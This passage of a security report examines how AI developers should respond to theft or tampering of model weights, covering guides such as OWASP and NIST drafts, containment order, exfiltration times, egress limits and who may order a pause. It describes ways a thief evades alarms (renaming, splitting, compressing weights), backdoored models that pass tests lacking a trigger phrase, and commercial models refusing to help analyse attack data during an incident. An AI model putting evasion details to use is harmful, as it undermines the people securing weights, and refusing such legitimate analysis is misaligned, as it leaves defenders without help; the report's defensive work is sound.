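- In preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds for action and agrees fallback arrangements with customers whose safety depends on the model.
- In monitoring and analysis, staff watch how the model behaves and how people use it, and pass worrying cases to decision-makers.
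- In execution, they apply the correction and alert governments, industry partners and customers.
- In recovery and follow-up, they repair the model, restore service and review what happened.

The framework applies only when the developer or another upstream party controls access to the model, for instance through an API. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-source models because nobody could enforce most of the restrictions on them, and the same reasoning applies to a stolen copy.

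The framework does include a scenario in which one company's leak affects another. Someone leaks the weights of Company B's most powerful model. A week later, users of the leaked model are writing prompts that get past the safeguards on a more capable model, which Company C sells through an API. Company C's filters catch some of the attacks, but the company cannot fix the weaknesses fast enough.

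Company C considers keeping the service open for trusted customers, but decides that attackers could use the leaked model to break into those accounts. It withdraws its model completely and moves safety-critical customers to weaker systems or human operators. It also informs government agencies and other developers, who discuss whether to withdraw their own models. Before restoring service, Company C obtains a copy of the leaked model and trains its defences against it.

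The scenario is hypothetical and assumes the leaked model is good enough to help defeat another company's safeguards. Still, it suggests that notification lists covering only regulators, police and customers are incomplete, because other developers may need to learn of a weight theft in time to protect their own services.

O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to set out in advance who may order a correction, including a chain of command for when the most senior people are unavailable. They also suggest considering shared authority, as with Toyota's Andon cord, which let any production worker stop the line. They do not recommend how to divide authority.

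O'Brien and colleagues are more specific about automation. They argue that software may need to act by itself where human intervention would come too late, and they give exfiltration of weights as an example of an irreversible act. Their argument for automation is therefore strongest while the weights are still being copied.

### Other guides and an unfinished NIST profile

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, addresses stolen model files more directly in its *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025). The guide is for security staff who may not know much about generative AI. One example alert is for a large outbound file with the extension .pt, which the PyTorch machine learning software uses for saved models. The guide labels this event "Model theft" and suggests that software automatically stop outbound data transfers and open an incident ticket.

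That rule gives responders a clear first action, but it would need changes before a large developer could use it. A thief can evade it by renaming a file or splitting it into pieces. Developers also move checkpoints between their own sites, so the rule would have to recognise approved destinations to avoid interrupting legitimate work.

To prepare for incidents, OWASP's guide recommends recording the format, size, checksum (a fingerprint similar to a hash), storage location, backup procedure and encryption status of every model file. With this record, responders could identify the model in a suspicious file and locate its other copies. The guide also suggests agreeing with cloud providers in advance on how to isolate a model quickly.

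OWASP's method for rating severity also suits theft. Responders score several kinds of impact from 1 to 4 and use the highest score to set the overall rating. The theft of a dangerous model could therefore count as critical even if the service kept working. In OWASP's example targets for a critical incident, the team begins containment within 15 minutes, finishes eradication within four hours and restores service within eight. The containment target is useful for a theft in progress, but the restoration target may not apply because a theft may not interrupt service.

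The word "exfiltration" can mislead readers of these guides. *Runtime conventional security threats*, a separate OWASP publication, uses "model exfiltration" to mean reproducing a model through normal use, and treats breaking into a live system to take its parameters as a different threat. Many security staff would call the break-in "exfiltration". The coalition's definition of model theft includes stolen weights, but its example is someone reverse engineering a chatbot to replicate its behaviour. A team that chose a playbook by its title could end up limiting API requests while an intruder took the stored checkpoints.

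*AI Model Theft*, an informal playbook on a personal GitHub site, lists systematic querying through an API, direct downloads of weights or checkpoints, and copying by an employee as separate routes to theft, and rates all of them critical. Its checks include looking for downloads of weights in storage logs, reviewing staff access to model repositories, and confirming where the company has registered its weights and checkpoints. These are sensible early steps, but the playbook has no institutional backing, so a developer should treat it as a checklist to test rather than an accepted standard.

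NIST is also preparing guidance on AI. In December 2025, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) published a preliminary draft of the Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile, IR 8596). A profile applies CSF 2.0 to the needs of a particular group. According to NIST, this one covers securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and resisting attacks that use AI.

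The comment period ended on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three online working sessions in April and May, one of them on extending the technical content. NIST now calls the document the *Cyber SI Profile*, where SI stands for super intelligence, and the project page lists its status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST planned to issue an initial public draft during 2026, before any final version, so developers cannot yet treat the profile as settled guidance.

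### Whether the gap is a fair criticism

These publications were mostly not meant for companies that train frontier models. NIST presents its draft as help for organisations adopting AI. OWASP includes a section on attacks against third-party model providers, which is most useful to those providers' customers. A bank that runs a customer service chatbot on someone else's model is much more likely to face prompt injection or leaked customer data than stolen weights, which it may not hold. Detailed logs of prompts and outputs are a sensible priority for such a bank.

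The Coalition for Secure AI's division of responsibilities supports this defence. The coalition makes providers, including the developers of base models, responsible for making models robust and securing the systems that run them. It assigns incident detection to the consumers of AI, meaning application developers and the organisations that use their products. Its RACI matrix, which shows who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task, has a row for taking a model offline but none for cutting off egress.

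The defence is weaker for the coalition than for the others, because the coalition includes model developers in its scope, tells readers to encrypt checkpoints and lists weight theft as an incident. The coalition could reply that copying files from storage is an ordinary breach, which the general standards already cover. OWASP similarly classes unauthorised access to extract or alter weights as a sign of conventional rather than AI-specific compromise.

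That classification is reasonable for the break-in, since investigators will use familiar methods to trace a stolen account or a misused key, but it does not help with what follows. In the general standards, recovery mostly means restoring systems and data, and the AI guides add ways to restore a model's behaviour. A developer whose weights have been copied by an intruder needs neither, and would have to write that part of the playbook itself.

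| Document | Intended user | Stages covered | What it offers on weight theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI | Security teams, AI engineers, managers and compliance staff | All stages, from preparation to lessons learned | Lists theft as an incident and advises encrypting checkpoints. No sample playbook for it. |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Frontier developers that control access to their models | Preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, recovery and follow-up | Calls exfiltration irreversible and shows how one company's leak can endanger another's service. No means of restricting a stolen copy. |
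| OWASP | Security staff without deep knowledge of generative AI | Preparation through to post-incident activity | Recommends an inventory of model files, and an alert that halts egress when a large model file leaves. |
| NIST | Organisations that develop or use AI, with an emphasis on adoption | Applies CSF 2.0 to AI | Still in draft, with no settled guidance. |
| *AI Model Theft* | Responders looking for an informal checklist | Includes investigation and classification of the theft | Separates direct theft from copying through an API and lists logs to check. |

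## Which stages carry over to a training cluster and which do not

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) judge that model theft and attacks on a model's integrity "fall largely outside existing frameworks". The experts they consulted in industry, government and civil society ranked response frameworks and playbooks third among the most cost-effective ways to improve AI security. Several of the authors disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security products or services. The paper describes what such playbooks should cover but leaves the procedures for others to write.

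The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of AI risks by an international group of experts, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Developers therefore have no known case to check a procedure against, and the best guide is how a cluster stores and uses its weights.

A step of the SANS cycle carries over if responders can follow the general procedure after filling in the names of their own systems. It needs additions if the procedure works but misses something important about weights. It needs replacing if a team could complete it and still not have dealt with the loss.

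### Preparation

The general standards call for inventories of data, a record of normal network traffic, contracts that cover incidents, and logs. Nelson and colleagues also want staff to update the inventory when an asset moves. Most companies need to do this only occasionally, but a training cluster produces new copies of the weights all day. A run saves a checkpoint and deletes an older one, a script writes a compressed version, and a researcher fine-tunes a copy for an experiment.

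A developer therefore needs a register of every copy, maintained by software because people will forget to update it. In the simplest arrangement, the storage system creates an entry whenever it saves a file of weights. The entry should include the file's hash, which responders will need to check for tampering. A weekly scan can then look for large files with no entry.

| Copy | Why it exists | What responders need to know about it |
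|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints from an unfinished run | To resume after a fault | The run and step it came from, and whether it includes the optimizer's state |
| Finished weights | To serve users | Every data centre and cloud provider that holds them |
| Compressed versions | To run the model more cheaply | The size, and how close the quality is to the original |
| Fine-tuned versions | For particular tasks or for research | The base model, and whether the training weakened its refusals |
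| Copies held by partners | For outside evaluation or on-premises use | A contact, the contract terms and the date for deletion |
| Backups and forensic copies | For recovery or investigation | Where the decryption key is, and who can reach it |

Compressed copies and copies without safeguards are easy to overlook. Compression stores each weight in fewer bits, so a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes at 16 bits per weight but only half a terabyte at four. The smaller file may work almost as well, and an alarm set for the size of the original would miss it. Safety researchers also make versions that no longer refuse dangerous requests, to measure what the model can do, and a thief who takes one would not need to remove any safeguards.

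The register would also help an intruder, since it shows where everything is. It needs the same protection as the weights, and responders need a copy outside the cluster that they can read after isolating the main network.

In addition to the register, the developer needs a list of who and what can read each copy. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommends that nobody have permanent access to critical systems. An employee who needs access gives a business reason and asks a colleague to approve it for a limited time. These approvals give responders a dated list of the people who could have opened a file on a particular night. This arrangement is harder to apply to software. A training job may have to read its last checkpoint at any hour if a machine fails, so its service account, the identity under which the job runs, usually keeps permanent access. The list should include these accounts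 too, and an intruder is likely to look for them.

A thief needs the decryption key to use a stolen encrypted file. Each entry in the register should therefore name the key that opens the file, the service that holds it and the people who can change the rules for releasing it. Giving each model its own key limits the damage if a thief obtains one. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a cloud provider's key service can release a key only to a machine that has proved which code it is running. Investigators can then use the service's log to list every machine that could decrypt the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that insecure backups may defeat this protection.

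The next item is a record of normal egress, showing which accounts send weights out of the network, where they send them, how much and how often. Inference servers mostly send text, so a large transfer from one stands out. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) assumes that a thief working over a network must move a large amount of data and that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. Under these assumptions, interrupting a transfer early is valuable.

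Agreements with cloud providers should cover what responders will ask in the first hour, including who at the provider can cut a network link, whether the provider will preserve its logs on request, and how long it normally keeps them. Partners who hold copies of the weights should be required to report a breach and to prove that they deleted their copies on time.

A training cluster should keep its logs longer than usual. If a stolen model turns up a year later, the access and network records may be the only way to tell which copy the thief took. A sensible rule is to keep records of checkpoint reads, key releases and outbound connections for as long as the weights would be dangerous or valuable in someone else's hands. These records are tiny compared with the weights. They should be stored where the cluster's administrators can't delete them, since an intruder may be using an administrator's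 account.

Responders should also test their investigation tools on real attack data. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that commercial models refused to help analyse such data during an incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, so its team had to use a model on its own machines.

The preparation stage needs additions. The general standards have the right categories, but an organisation could satisfy them by listing its databases and still miss most of its copies of the weights.

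### Identification

Written criteria for declaring an incident are hard to apply to weight theft because proof may come late or never. Proof would require either a complete record of the transfer or finding the model in someone else's possession, and a competent intruder will try to prevent both.

The criteria should therefore allow staff to declare an incident on suspicion. This is compatible with Revision 3, which lets them take assumed characteristics into account. A developer can define a "suspected weight compromise", which permits measures that staff can easily reverse, and a "confirmed" one, which permits costlier measures. The following events would be reasonable triggers for the suspected level:

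- An account reads a checkpoint that none of its jobs needs, or reads many checkpoints one after another.
- A machine with no scheduled job asks for a decryption key.
- A large transfer goes to a destination that nobody has approved.
- Logging stops on a system that holds weights.
- A checkpoint's hash no longer matches the register, or a scan finds a copy with no entry.
- An intruder has obtained administrator credentials for storage, keys or the job scheduler, even if no data appears to have moved.
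- A partner, a cloud provider or the police report that the weights may be in the wrong hands.

Traffic is the hardest of these signs to use because staff routinely move checkpoints. If a cluster makes 2,000 large transfers a day and an alarm wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff would get two false alarms a day, or 730 a year. If the alarm also caught one real theft that year, only one alert in 731 would be genuine, and staff would probably have stopped taking the alarm seriously by then.

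Combining signals greatly reduces errors. If a second check is also wrong once in a thousand times, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, the two would wrongly agree less than once a year. In practice, they would wrongly agree more often because errors tend to coincide, for instance when engineers move a run to a new data centre and forget to update both systems.

The most useful second check is to match each checkpoint read with the job that needed it. The storage log records that an account read a file, and the scheduler's log should record a job that was starting or recovering at that moment. A read with no matching job deserves attention whatever its size. An intruder who controls the scheduler could fake a job to hide the theft, so responders also need records from network equipment that the scheduler cannot alter.

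#### The conflict with confidential computing

Confidential computing, one of the strongest protections for weights, makes it harder to identify an incident. It runs a program inside an enclave, an area of a machine that the hardware seals off. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that even the operating system's kernel, its most privileged part, cannot read the enclave's memory, and that the hardware disables debugging tools inside it. RAND's report strongly recommends the technique for models that need SL4 or SL5 protection. For such models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that a developer may want to block its own direct access to the weights from the start of training.

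Malware can hide from the system it has infected, so investigators usually prefer to examine a virtual machine from outside, through the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a shared computer. Schwarz and Rossow (2024) explain in *00SEVen* that confidential virtual machines block this method because their designers assume that the cloud operator may be hostile. Attackers can still break into such a machine through flaws in the software it runs. The owner can install forensic tools inside, but an intruder with full control of the operating system can tamper with them.

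Schwarz and Rossow built a prototype that restores the owner's ability to inspect a virtual machine. It uses a feature of AMD processors to run a small agent inside the machine at a higher privilege level than the operating system. The owner connects to the agent over an encrypted channel and can pause the machine and read its memory. Neither the intruder nor the cloud operator can see the results. The prototype performed reasonably well in tests on real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence.

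The design does not settle the matter for a training cluster. It assumes that the intruder and the cloud operator are not working together, which a developer worried about a state might not accept. It also inspects a processor's memory, while weights in use sit mainly in the memory of accelerators. Accelerators with built-in support for confidential computing disable their own debugging features while they work. An agent that can read all of a machine's memory also creates another way to reach any weights there. Gekker and colleagues list uncertainty about how to respond to an incident "without inspecting enclave state" among the barriers that keep organisations from using confidential computing.

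For a dangerous model, the protection is worth the loss of visibility, because an intruder who can't read the memory can't copy the weights from it. But the playbook has to name the evidence that investigators will use instead: records of key releases, the signed proofs of which code each enclave ran, and network records from outside the enclave. The developer also has to decide in advance whether to include a forensic agent, because adding one later changes the code inside the enclave, and a properly configured key service would then not release the key.

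Identification needs additions, mostly in the form of triggers and records. Revision 3 already contains the rule that matters most.

### Containment

The general containment measures work on a cluster, but the playbook has to state the consequences of each one. Staff may hesitate to stop a run that uses thousands of accelerators, and they will hesitate longer if nobody has worked out those consequences beforehand.

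| Action | What it stops | Effect on evidence | Effect on the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut egress | Copying over the network | Leaves disks and logs intact but may alert the intruder. A script should record open connections first. | Usually continues, because accelerators use an internal network. Jobs that fetch outside data fail. |
| Revoke credentials and keys | New logins, and new releases from the key service. Keys that the intruder has already copied still work. | Little, if staff disable accounts and do not delete them. | Continues until a job has to read or write a checkpoint. |
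| Make storage read-only | Tampering with stored files, but not copying. | Protects files and logs from deletion. | Cannot save its progress. |
| Disconnect storage | Both tampering and copying. | Protects the files, but investigators need a separate way in. | Cannot save or resume. |
| Pause jobs | Malicious code inside a job. | Suspending a job keeps its memory. Shutting the machine down destroys it. | Stops, and may lose all work since the last checkpoint. |

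*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends similar first steps for a different problem, an AI agent with a hidden harmful behaviour. They include revoking the agent's credentials, blocking egress and making shared storage read-only. These steps work even before anyone knows where the intruder or the fault is.

The best order for the containment steps depends on the suspected harm. For theft, responders should cut egress first, then revoke credentials and disconnect the storage. Pausing the run can usually wait, since it would not stop an attacker with a stolen storage account from reading files. For tampering, they should first make storage read-only and turn off any process that automatically deletes old checkpoints to save space, because the next one deleted may be the last clean copy.

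Engineers who pause a training run must decide whether to save a final checkpoint first. Saving one keeps the work but may preserve altered weights, and it creates another copy while an intruder may still be present. If they don't save, they lose the work done since the last checkpoint, which is at most 10,000 accelerator-hours on a cluster of 10,000 accelerators that saves once an hour. A reasonable default is to save the final checkpoint to a quarantined store with its own key and treat it as evidence until someone has cleared it.

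Containment needs modest additions. The playbook should also say how long each measure lasts before someone has to renew it, which parts of the customer-facing service stay up, and how to apply the same measures to copies of the weights at cloud providers and partners.

### Eradication

Eradication usually means wiping machines and reinstalling them from a known good image. On a cluster, this will fail if the intruder has altered the systems that install and control the machines.

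The scheduler, container images and service accounts deserve particular attention. The scheduler assigns jobs to machines, so anyone who controls it can run code across the whole cluster. A container image is the packaged software from which each job starts, so a program hidden in it comes back every time a job restarts. Service accounts hold the standing permissions that an intruder would most like to keep.

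Engineers should first rebuild the systems that manage identities and keys, then the scheduler, the container images (from reviewed source code), and the worker machines. They should issue new service credentials last, because sending them to a machine that is still compromised would expose them to the intruder.

Eradication carries over to a training cluster once the playbook lists the cluster's components. The work is laborious but familiar, because any company that runs software on many machines has similar controllers and images.

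### Recovery after tampering

After tampering, restoring from backups is the right approach, but checking a checkpoint takes more than checking an ordinary file.

The first check is to compare the checkpoint's hash with the one in the register. A match shows that nobody has changed the file since the storage system recorded the hash, but not that the weights were sound at that moment. If an intruder had interfered with the training job or its data, the cluster would have saved altered weights with a valid hash.

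Engineers choosing a checkpoint to restore need its provenance, a record of the run, code, data and earlier checkpoint that produced it. The safest choice is the latest checkpoint that predates the intruder's first known access and comes from a chain of clean predecessors. If the intruder had access for three weeks, the developer may lose three weeks of training. Tests can't reliably show that a later checkpoint is safe, because a model trained to misbehave only after a particular phrase can pass every test that doesn't contain it.

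The weights are also only one part of a working model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends that investigators also hash the tokenizer (which splits text into pieces for the model), adapters (small add-on files of weights), the software that runs the model, and its configuration. An attacker can change a model's behavior through any of these without touching the main weights. Conversely, malicious code in a software package does not prove that anyone has altered what the model learned.

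After restoring everything from verified sources, the developer should rerun its capability and safety tests, compare the results with the old ones, and then restore network access and other permissions in stages. The same analysis recommends keeping at least one recovery copy offline or under separate administration, in case the attacker targets the backups. For weights, this conflicts with the aim of keeping few copies. Encrypting the offline copy and storing its key elsewhere is a fair compromise.

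This branch of recovery needs additions. Its aim, a return to a trusted state, is the same as in the general standards.

### Recovery after theft

The general standards end an incident when systems are back to normal, but systems run normally throughout a quiet theft, so there may be nothing to restore. A team that applied this test literally could close the incident on the day it discovered the theft. Keeping the incident open until every stolen copy is gone would mean never closing it, because nobody can prove that no copies remain. Staff would keep working under emergency powers until those powers became routine.

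A better end state is one in which the intruder has no access, the developer understands what it has lost, and a named person manages the remaining danger as continuing work. The incident could close when all five of these conditions hold:

1. The developer has removed the intruder's access, changed the credentials and keys, and found no sign of a return during a monitoring period fixed in advance, such as 30 days.
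2. Every copy in the register has a written finding of "taken", "not taken" or "cannot tell". The team treats "cannot tell" as "taken". The findings also cover keys, source code and the optimizer's state.
3. The developer has assessed what the stolen model could do for a capable thief who had removed its safeguards.
4. The people who could reduce the harm have received a warning in time to act on it, with enough detail to be useful.
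5. A named owner has the budget and authority to watch for the stolen model, with written conditions for reopening the incident and a date for the next review.

The third condition is based on the worst case because a stolen copy comes without most safeguards. Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge from the weights themselves, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) notes that a little further training may restore it. An assessment of the model customers use would therefore understate the danger.

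The fourth condition goes beyond the notices that companies send to customers and regulators. The Frontier Model Forum already lists early warning systems as one way developers can help outside defenders. If the model is good at finding flaws in software, the developer can use its own copy to search widely used programs and report flaws before the thief exploits them. If the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the warning should go to public health agencies and the companies that make DNA to order. Other AI developers also need a warning, because attackers could use the stolen model to get past their safeguards, as in O'Brien and colleagues' scenario. The developer's own service is at risk too, since the thief can practise attacks on the stolen copy in private.

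Suppose an intruder reads a compressed version of a released model and a checkpoint from an unfinished training run, without interrupting the service. Logs prove that the compressed model left the network, but the records for the checkpoint are incomplete. Under the ordinary test, the incident would be over once engineers had rebuilt the affected systems, but the five conditions would also require the team to treat the checkpoint as stolen, test what it can do and warn the right people. That extra work could take weeks, and it is the part of the response most likely to protect anyone.

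A company could meet these conditions on paper and announce that the matter was closed while the model was still doing harm, because conditions 3 and 4 measure work done rather than harm avoided. To reduce this risk, the record should give separate dates for the end of the response and the end of the watch, and the company should not describe the end of the response as the end of the danger. Someone outside the response team should also confirm that the conditions hold. The watch can end when the model no longer gives a thief anything important that is not freely available.

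The recovery stage needs replacing when weights are stolen. This test is better than either alternative because a developer can meet it, it does not depend on facts that only the thief knows, and it keeps someone responsible after the response team finishes its work. No standard contains the test and nobody has tried it in a real theft, so a developer should rehearse it before relying on it.

### Lessons learned

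Nelson and colleagues want organisations to consider past incidents when they review their security strategy. For a developer of frontier models, the main decision in that review is whether to train its next model, which will probably be more capable, on the same cluster, as it may be planning to do.

An intrusion is evidence about a site's actual security level. If a criminal group steals weights from a cluster that the company had rated at SL3, a level that should stop such groups, the rating was wrong. Reviewers should correct it and reassess the ratings of other sites with the same design.

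The company should then decide whether the next model may be trained or stored there. Some developers already link security to capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy in which Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, promises measures from RAND's report "if and when we observe evidence" that its models are proficient in certain dangerous areas. The evaluators scored the company's containment thresholds at 25 per cent and asked for a more explicit link between risk thresholds and security measures.

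A rule like that takes effect too late, because by the time tests reveal a dangerous ability, the checkpoints that contain it are already on disk. The company needs to forecast the next model's abilities before the run starts, and a breach should trigger a review just as a worrying test result would. By then, the company should also have shown that it has fixed the cause of the incident and that testers using the intruder's methods now fail. If it can't, it should train the model elsewhere or wait. The general standards need additions at this step because they call for improvements but do not make new work depend on them.

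### The comparison with trade secrets

A sceptical security chief could reply that none of this is special, since nobody can recall stolen source code or chip designs either. Companies have lost such secrets for decades and have coped with ordinary playbooks, lawyers and the police. Gekker and colleagues mention a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets. Since no theft of weights is publicly confirmed, a special procedure might also take time away from handling attacks that happen every week.

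Much of this is right. Irreversibility alone does not justify a new playbook, and an intruder who steals weights uses the same accounts and vulnerabilities as one who steals source code. If the model has no dangerous abilities, its theft is a commercial loss, and the company that bears the loss can reasonably decide when to close the incident. The third and fourth closure conditions would then take an afternoon to meet.

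The argument is weaker when the model could help someone cause serious harm. Theft of a trade secret mainly hurts its owner, but theft of a dangerous model may hurt people with no connection to the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that thieves would not face the commercial, legal and reputational pressures that encourage developers to be careful. The developer's own losses are therefore the wrong measure for deciding when to close the incident.

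Weights are not unique in this respect, since stolen hacking tools or weapons designs can also injure strangers. The relevant difference is how dangerous the stolen item is, but most companies' playbooks were not written for dangerous items of any kind. The objection therefore shows that developers do not need a separate playbook for every stage, but they still need new rules for recovery, closure and warnings when a model is dangerous. They can add these rules to their general plan as a supplement for weights.

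| SANS step | What a training environment changes | Procedure to add | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Software creates copies constantly, and partners hold others. | A register of copies, lists of readers and keys, normal egress levels, provider agreements and long-lived logs | Needs additions |
| Identification | Theft leaves the original in place, large transfers are routine, and enclaves hide memory. | Declaration on suspicion, matching of reads to jobs, and substitutes for memory evidence | Needs additions |
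| Containment | Each measure has a different effect on evidence and on a costly run. | An order of actions for theft and another for tampering, with time limits | Needs additions |
| Eradication | Schedulers and container images can reinfect clean machines. | A list of components and the order in which to rebuild them | Carries over |
| Recovery after tampering | A valid hash does not prove that the weights were sound. | Checks of provenance, restoration of the whole model and fresh evaluation | Needs additions |
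| Recovery after theft | Restoring service does nothing about the stolen copy. | A new end state with five conditions for closure | Needs replacing |
| Lessons learned | A more capable model may soon occupy the same cluster. | A corrected security level and a decision on whether the next model may go there | Needs additions |

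## Who decides what, and how fast

Even with the right containment steps written down, a developer can lose its weights while staff look for someone authorised to approve the first step. Nelson and colleagues leave it to each organisation to decide who makes which decision. The Coalition for Secure AI offers a starting point in its RACI matrix.

### The people missing from the coalition's matrix

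The matrix has four roles and five activities, and whoever is accountable for an activity has the final say on it. The incident commander is accountable for declaring an incident, taking a model offline and reporting on the incident afterwards. An AI engineer is responsible for carrying out those three tasks, and is both responsible and accountable for the technical investigation. Legal staff are accountable for external communications.

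The coalition presents the matrix as an example to adapt and tells companies to define roles, authority and decision thresholds before an incident. Its second matrix lists more roles but covers only playbook maintenance, such as version control and digital signatures.

Four roles may be enough when someone tricks a chatbot into saying something harmful. A response to weight theft needs at least these as well:

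- A forensic lead. The engineer in charge of the investigation may have built the system that failed, or may hold an account that can read the weights. Someone else should judge what the evidence shows.
- The owner of the training run, who knows whether a checkpoint read is normal and what a pause would cost.
- The compute provider, which may be the only party able to cut a physical link or preserve the logs of its own network.
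- A government liaison, who has the right contacts before the incident starts.
- The chief executive or the board, for the costliest decisions and for cases in which the head of security has a conflict of interest.
- A deputy for every role, because the first choice may be asleep or on a plane.

The matrix also has no time limits. Legal staff are "consulted" about taking a model offline, which normally means the commander hears from them before deciding. At night, waiting for their advice could take longer than the theft. The commander is also accountable for declaring the incident, but a company that appoints a commander for each incident has none until someone declares it. An on-call commander with standing authority would solve this problem.

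Other guidance on stopping AI systems does not settle who should stop the theft of model weights. *The Law of Stop* (2026) covers legal and voluntary powers to halt AI, including NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, in which NIST calls for organisations to assign responsibility for deactivating systems whose performance is inconsistent with their intended use. A model still performs as intended while someone copies its weights, so a company could follow that advice and have nobody assigned to stop the copying.

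### How long a theft takes

The time available depends on the size of the file and the speed of the link. A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each is two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Dividing that by the speed of the link in bits per second gives the shortest time in which a thief could move it. The table also shows smaller versions of the same model.

| Link speed | Full model (2 TB) | Four bits per parameter (500 GB) | 16-fold compression (125 GB) | 100-fold compression (20 GB) |
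|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | 100 seconds | 16 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 67 minutes | 17 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours | 2.8 hours | 27 minutes |

Suppose an analyst has to call a security manager, who calls the head of security, who calls an executive, and each call and briefing takes 20 minutes. Approval then takes an hour. A link of about 4.4 gigabits per second can carry the full model in that time, so on any faster link the whole file could be stolen before the executive approves a response.

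These figures assume that the thief uses the full capacity of a single link, that the storage system can supply data at that speed, and that the alarm sounds as the transfer begins. The defender has more time if the thief copies slowly to avoid notice, and less if the thief uses several links at once. In practice, the alarm will usually come some minutes after the transfer starts, which also leaves less time to respond.

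Compression is the most important uncertainty. According to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, an attacker could shrink a model 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality, given some further training afterwards. The 16-fold result comes from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, and the evidence for greater compression of large models is less direct. Still, a developer would be unwise to plan around the left-hand column alone. On a fast link, a person cannot reliably make the first decision in time, so the company needs either an automatic response or a slower link.

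### How egress limits buy time

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a network. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network, whatever method they used. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a speed limit that still allows the weights to be copied, for instance for backups, but makes copying slow enough that staff can detect and stop a theft. The limit works only if it covers every outgoing connection from every place that stores the weights.

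Thiergart and colleagues would enforce the egress limit in hardware, so that it holds even if nobody notices the intruder. Staff would have to carry larger transfers between sites on encrypted physical media, which might rule out training one model across several data centres. Anthropic already uses egress limits, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

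To make the theft of a two-terabyte model take a week, a developer would have to cap the link at about 26 megabits per second. If the thief could compress the model by a factor of 16, the cap would have to be about 1.7 megabits per second. Customers' answers may have to cross the same link, so a strict cap can also slow the service. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing the answers, since text generally compresses better than weights, and giving the most capable models the strictest caps.

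A slow transfer also gives staff more chances to notice it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* uses a simple model in which the defender has a fixed probability, d, of detecting the thief each day, so the chance of escaping notice for T days is (1 − d)^T. If d is 5 per cent, a theft that takes 64 days has about a 4 per cent chance of succeeding. Compressing the weights by a factor of 16 cuts the theft to four days and raises that chance to 81 per cent.

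None of this helps against an employee who leaves the building with the weights on a drive. A developer needs physical security and staff checks to guard against that.

### When a suspicion justifies action

Responders will usually have to decide how to act without knowing whether a theft is under way. Nelson and colleagues list risk factors for such decisions but give no formula. Comparing the expected losses from each option gives a basic one.

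Let C be the cost of an action, p the probability that the theft is real, and L the loss that acting now would prevent if the theft is real. The expected loss from waiting is p × L, so the company should act when this is greater than C, which is when p is greater than C/L.

As an illustration, suppose that a company can pause a run on 100,000 accelerators for ten hours at a cost of $3 million, or $3 per accelerator-hour, and that pausing during a real theft would avert a loss of $600 million. The threshold for pausing is then a 0.5 per cent probability of theft. The company could accept up to 199 false alarms for each real theft, because 200 pauses would cost $600 million.

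L is the loss that this action would avert, not the value of the model. If someone has already cut egress, a pause may avert only another $30 million in losses, and the threshold rises to 10 per cent. L also depends on the speed of the link. In ten minutes, a thief can move 750 gigabytes at 10 gigabits per second but only 7.5 gigabytes at 100 megabits per second. On the slower link, responders can usually take those ten minutes to check whether the alarm is real.

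The rule has serious weaknesses. There is no agreed way to price the theft of a dangerous model, and without a publicly confirmed case there is little basis for estimating p. Much of the loss may also fall on outsiders. If they would bear $540 million of the $600 million, a company that counted only its own losses would set the threshold at 5 per cent and accept no more than 19 false alarms for each real theft. A company should therefore agree on L in advance, include harm to outsiders, and not leave the estimate to whoever pays for the training run.

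The rule also counts every false alarm equally, but people trust alerts less after repeated false alarms. O'Brien and colleagues warn developers to design automatic alerts that do not cause alert fatigue. Staff who have paused a run fifty times for nothing will probably hesitate the next time, or quietly raise the threshold. Because false alarms also reduce trust, the company should aim for far fewer than 199.

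Cheap actions can have much lower thresholds. An alarm that is right once in 731 times (about 0.14 per cent) does not justify a $3 million pause, but it easily justifies blocking one connection for ten minutes if that costs $1,000. The company can automate the block and have people investigate only the alarms that come with a second sign of theft.

### A proposal for decision rights

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) judges real authority by whether someone inside an organisation can stop a system or only recommend that others do. The paper compares this to a rocket launch, where a "no-go" from any station holds the countdown. For weight theft, this means one authorised person can stop a system, but several must agree before it restarts.

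O'Brien and colleagues give the example of the COVID-19 vaccine trials, in which a company or its independent safety board could pause a trial after a participant fell ill, but regulators reviewed the decision to restart. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one trial. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this process can be cumbersome. A developer that copied it would have to accept some long delays.

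A company should also choose its outside helpers in advance, because vetting them during an incident would take too long. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) suggests that companies could call on experts from government or independent organisations whom they have already vetted.

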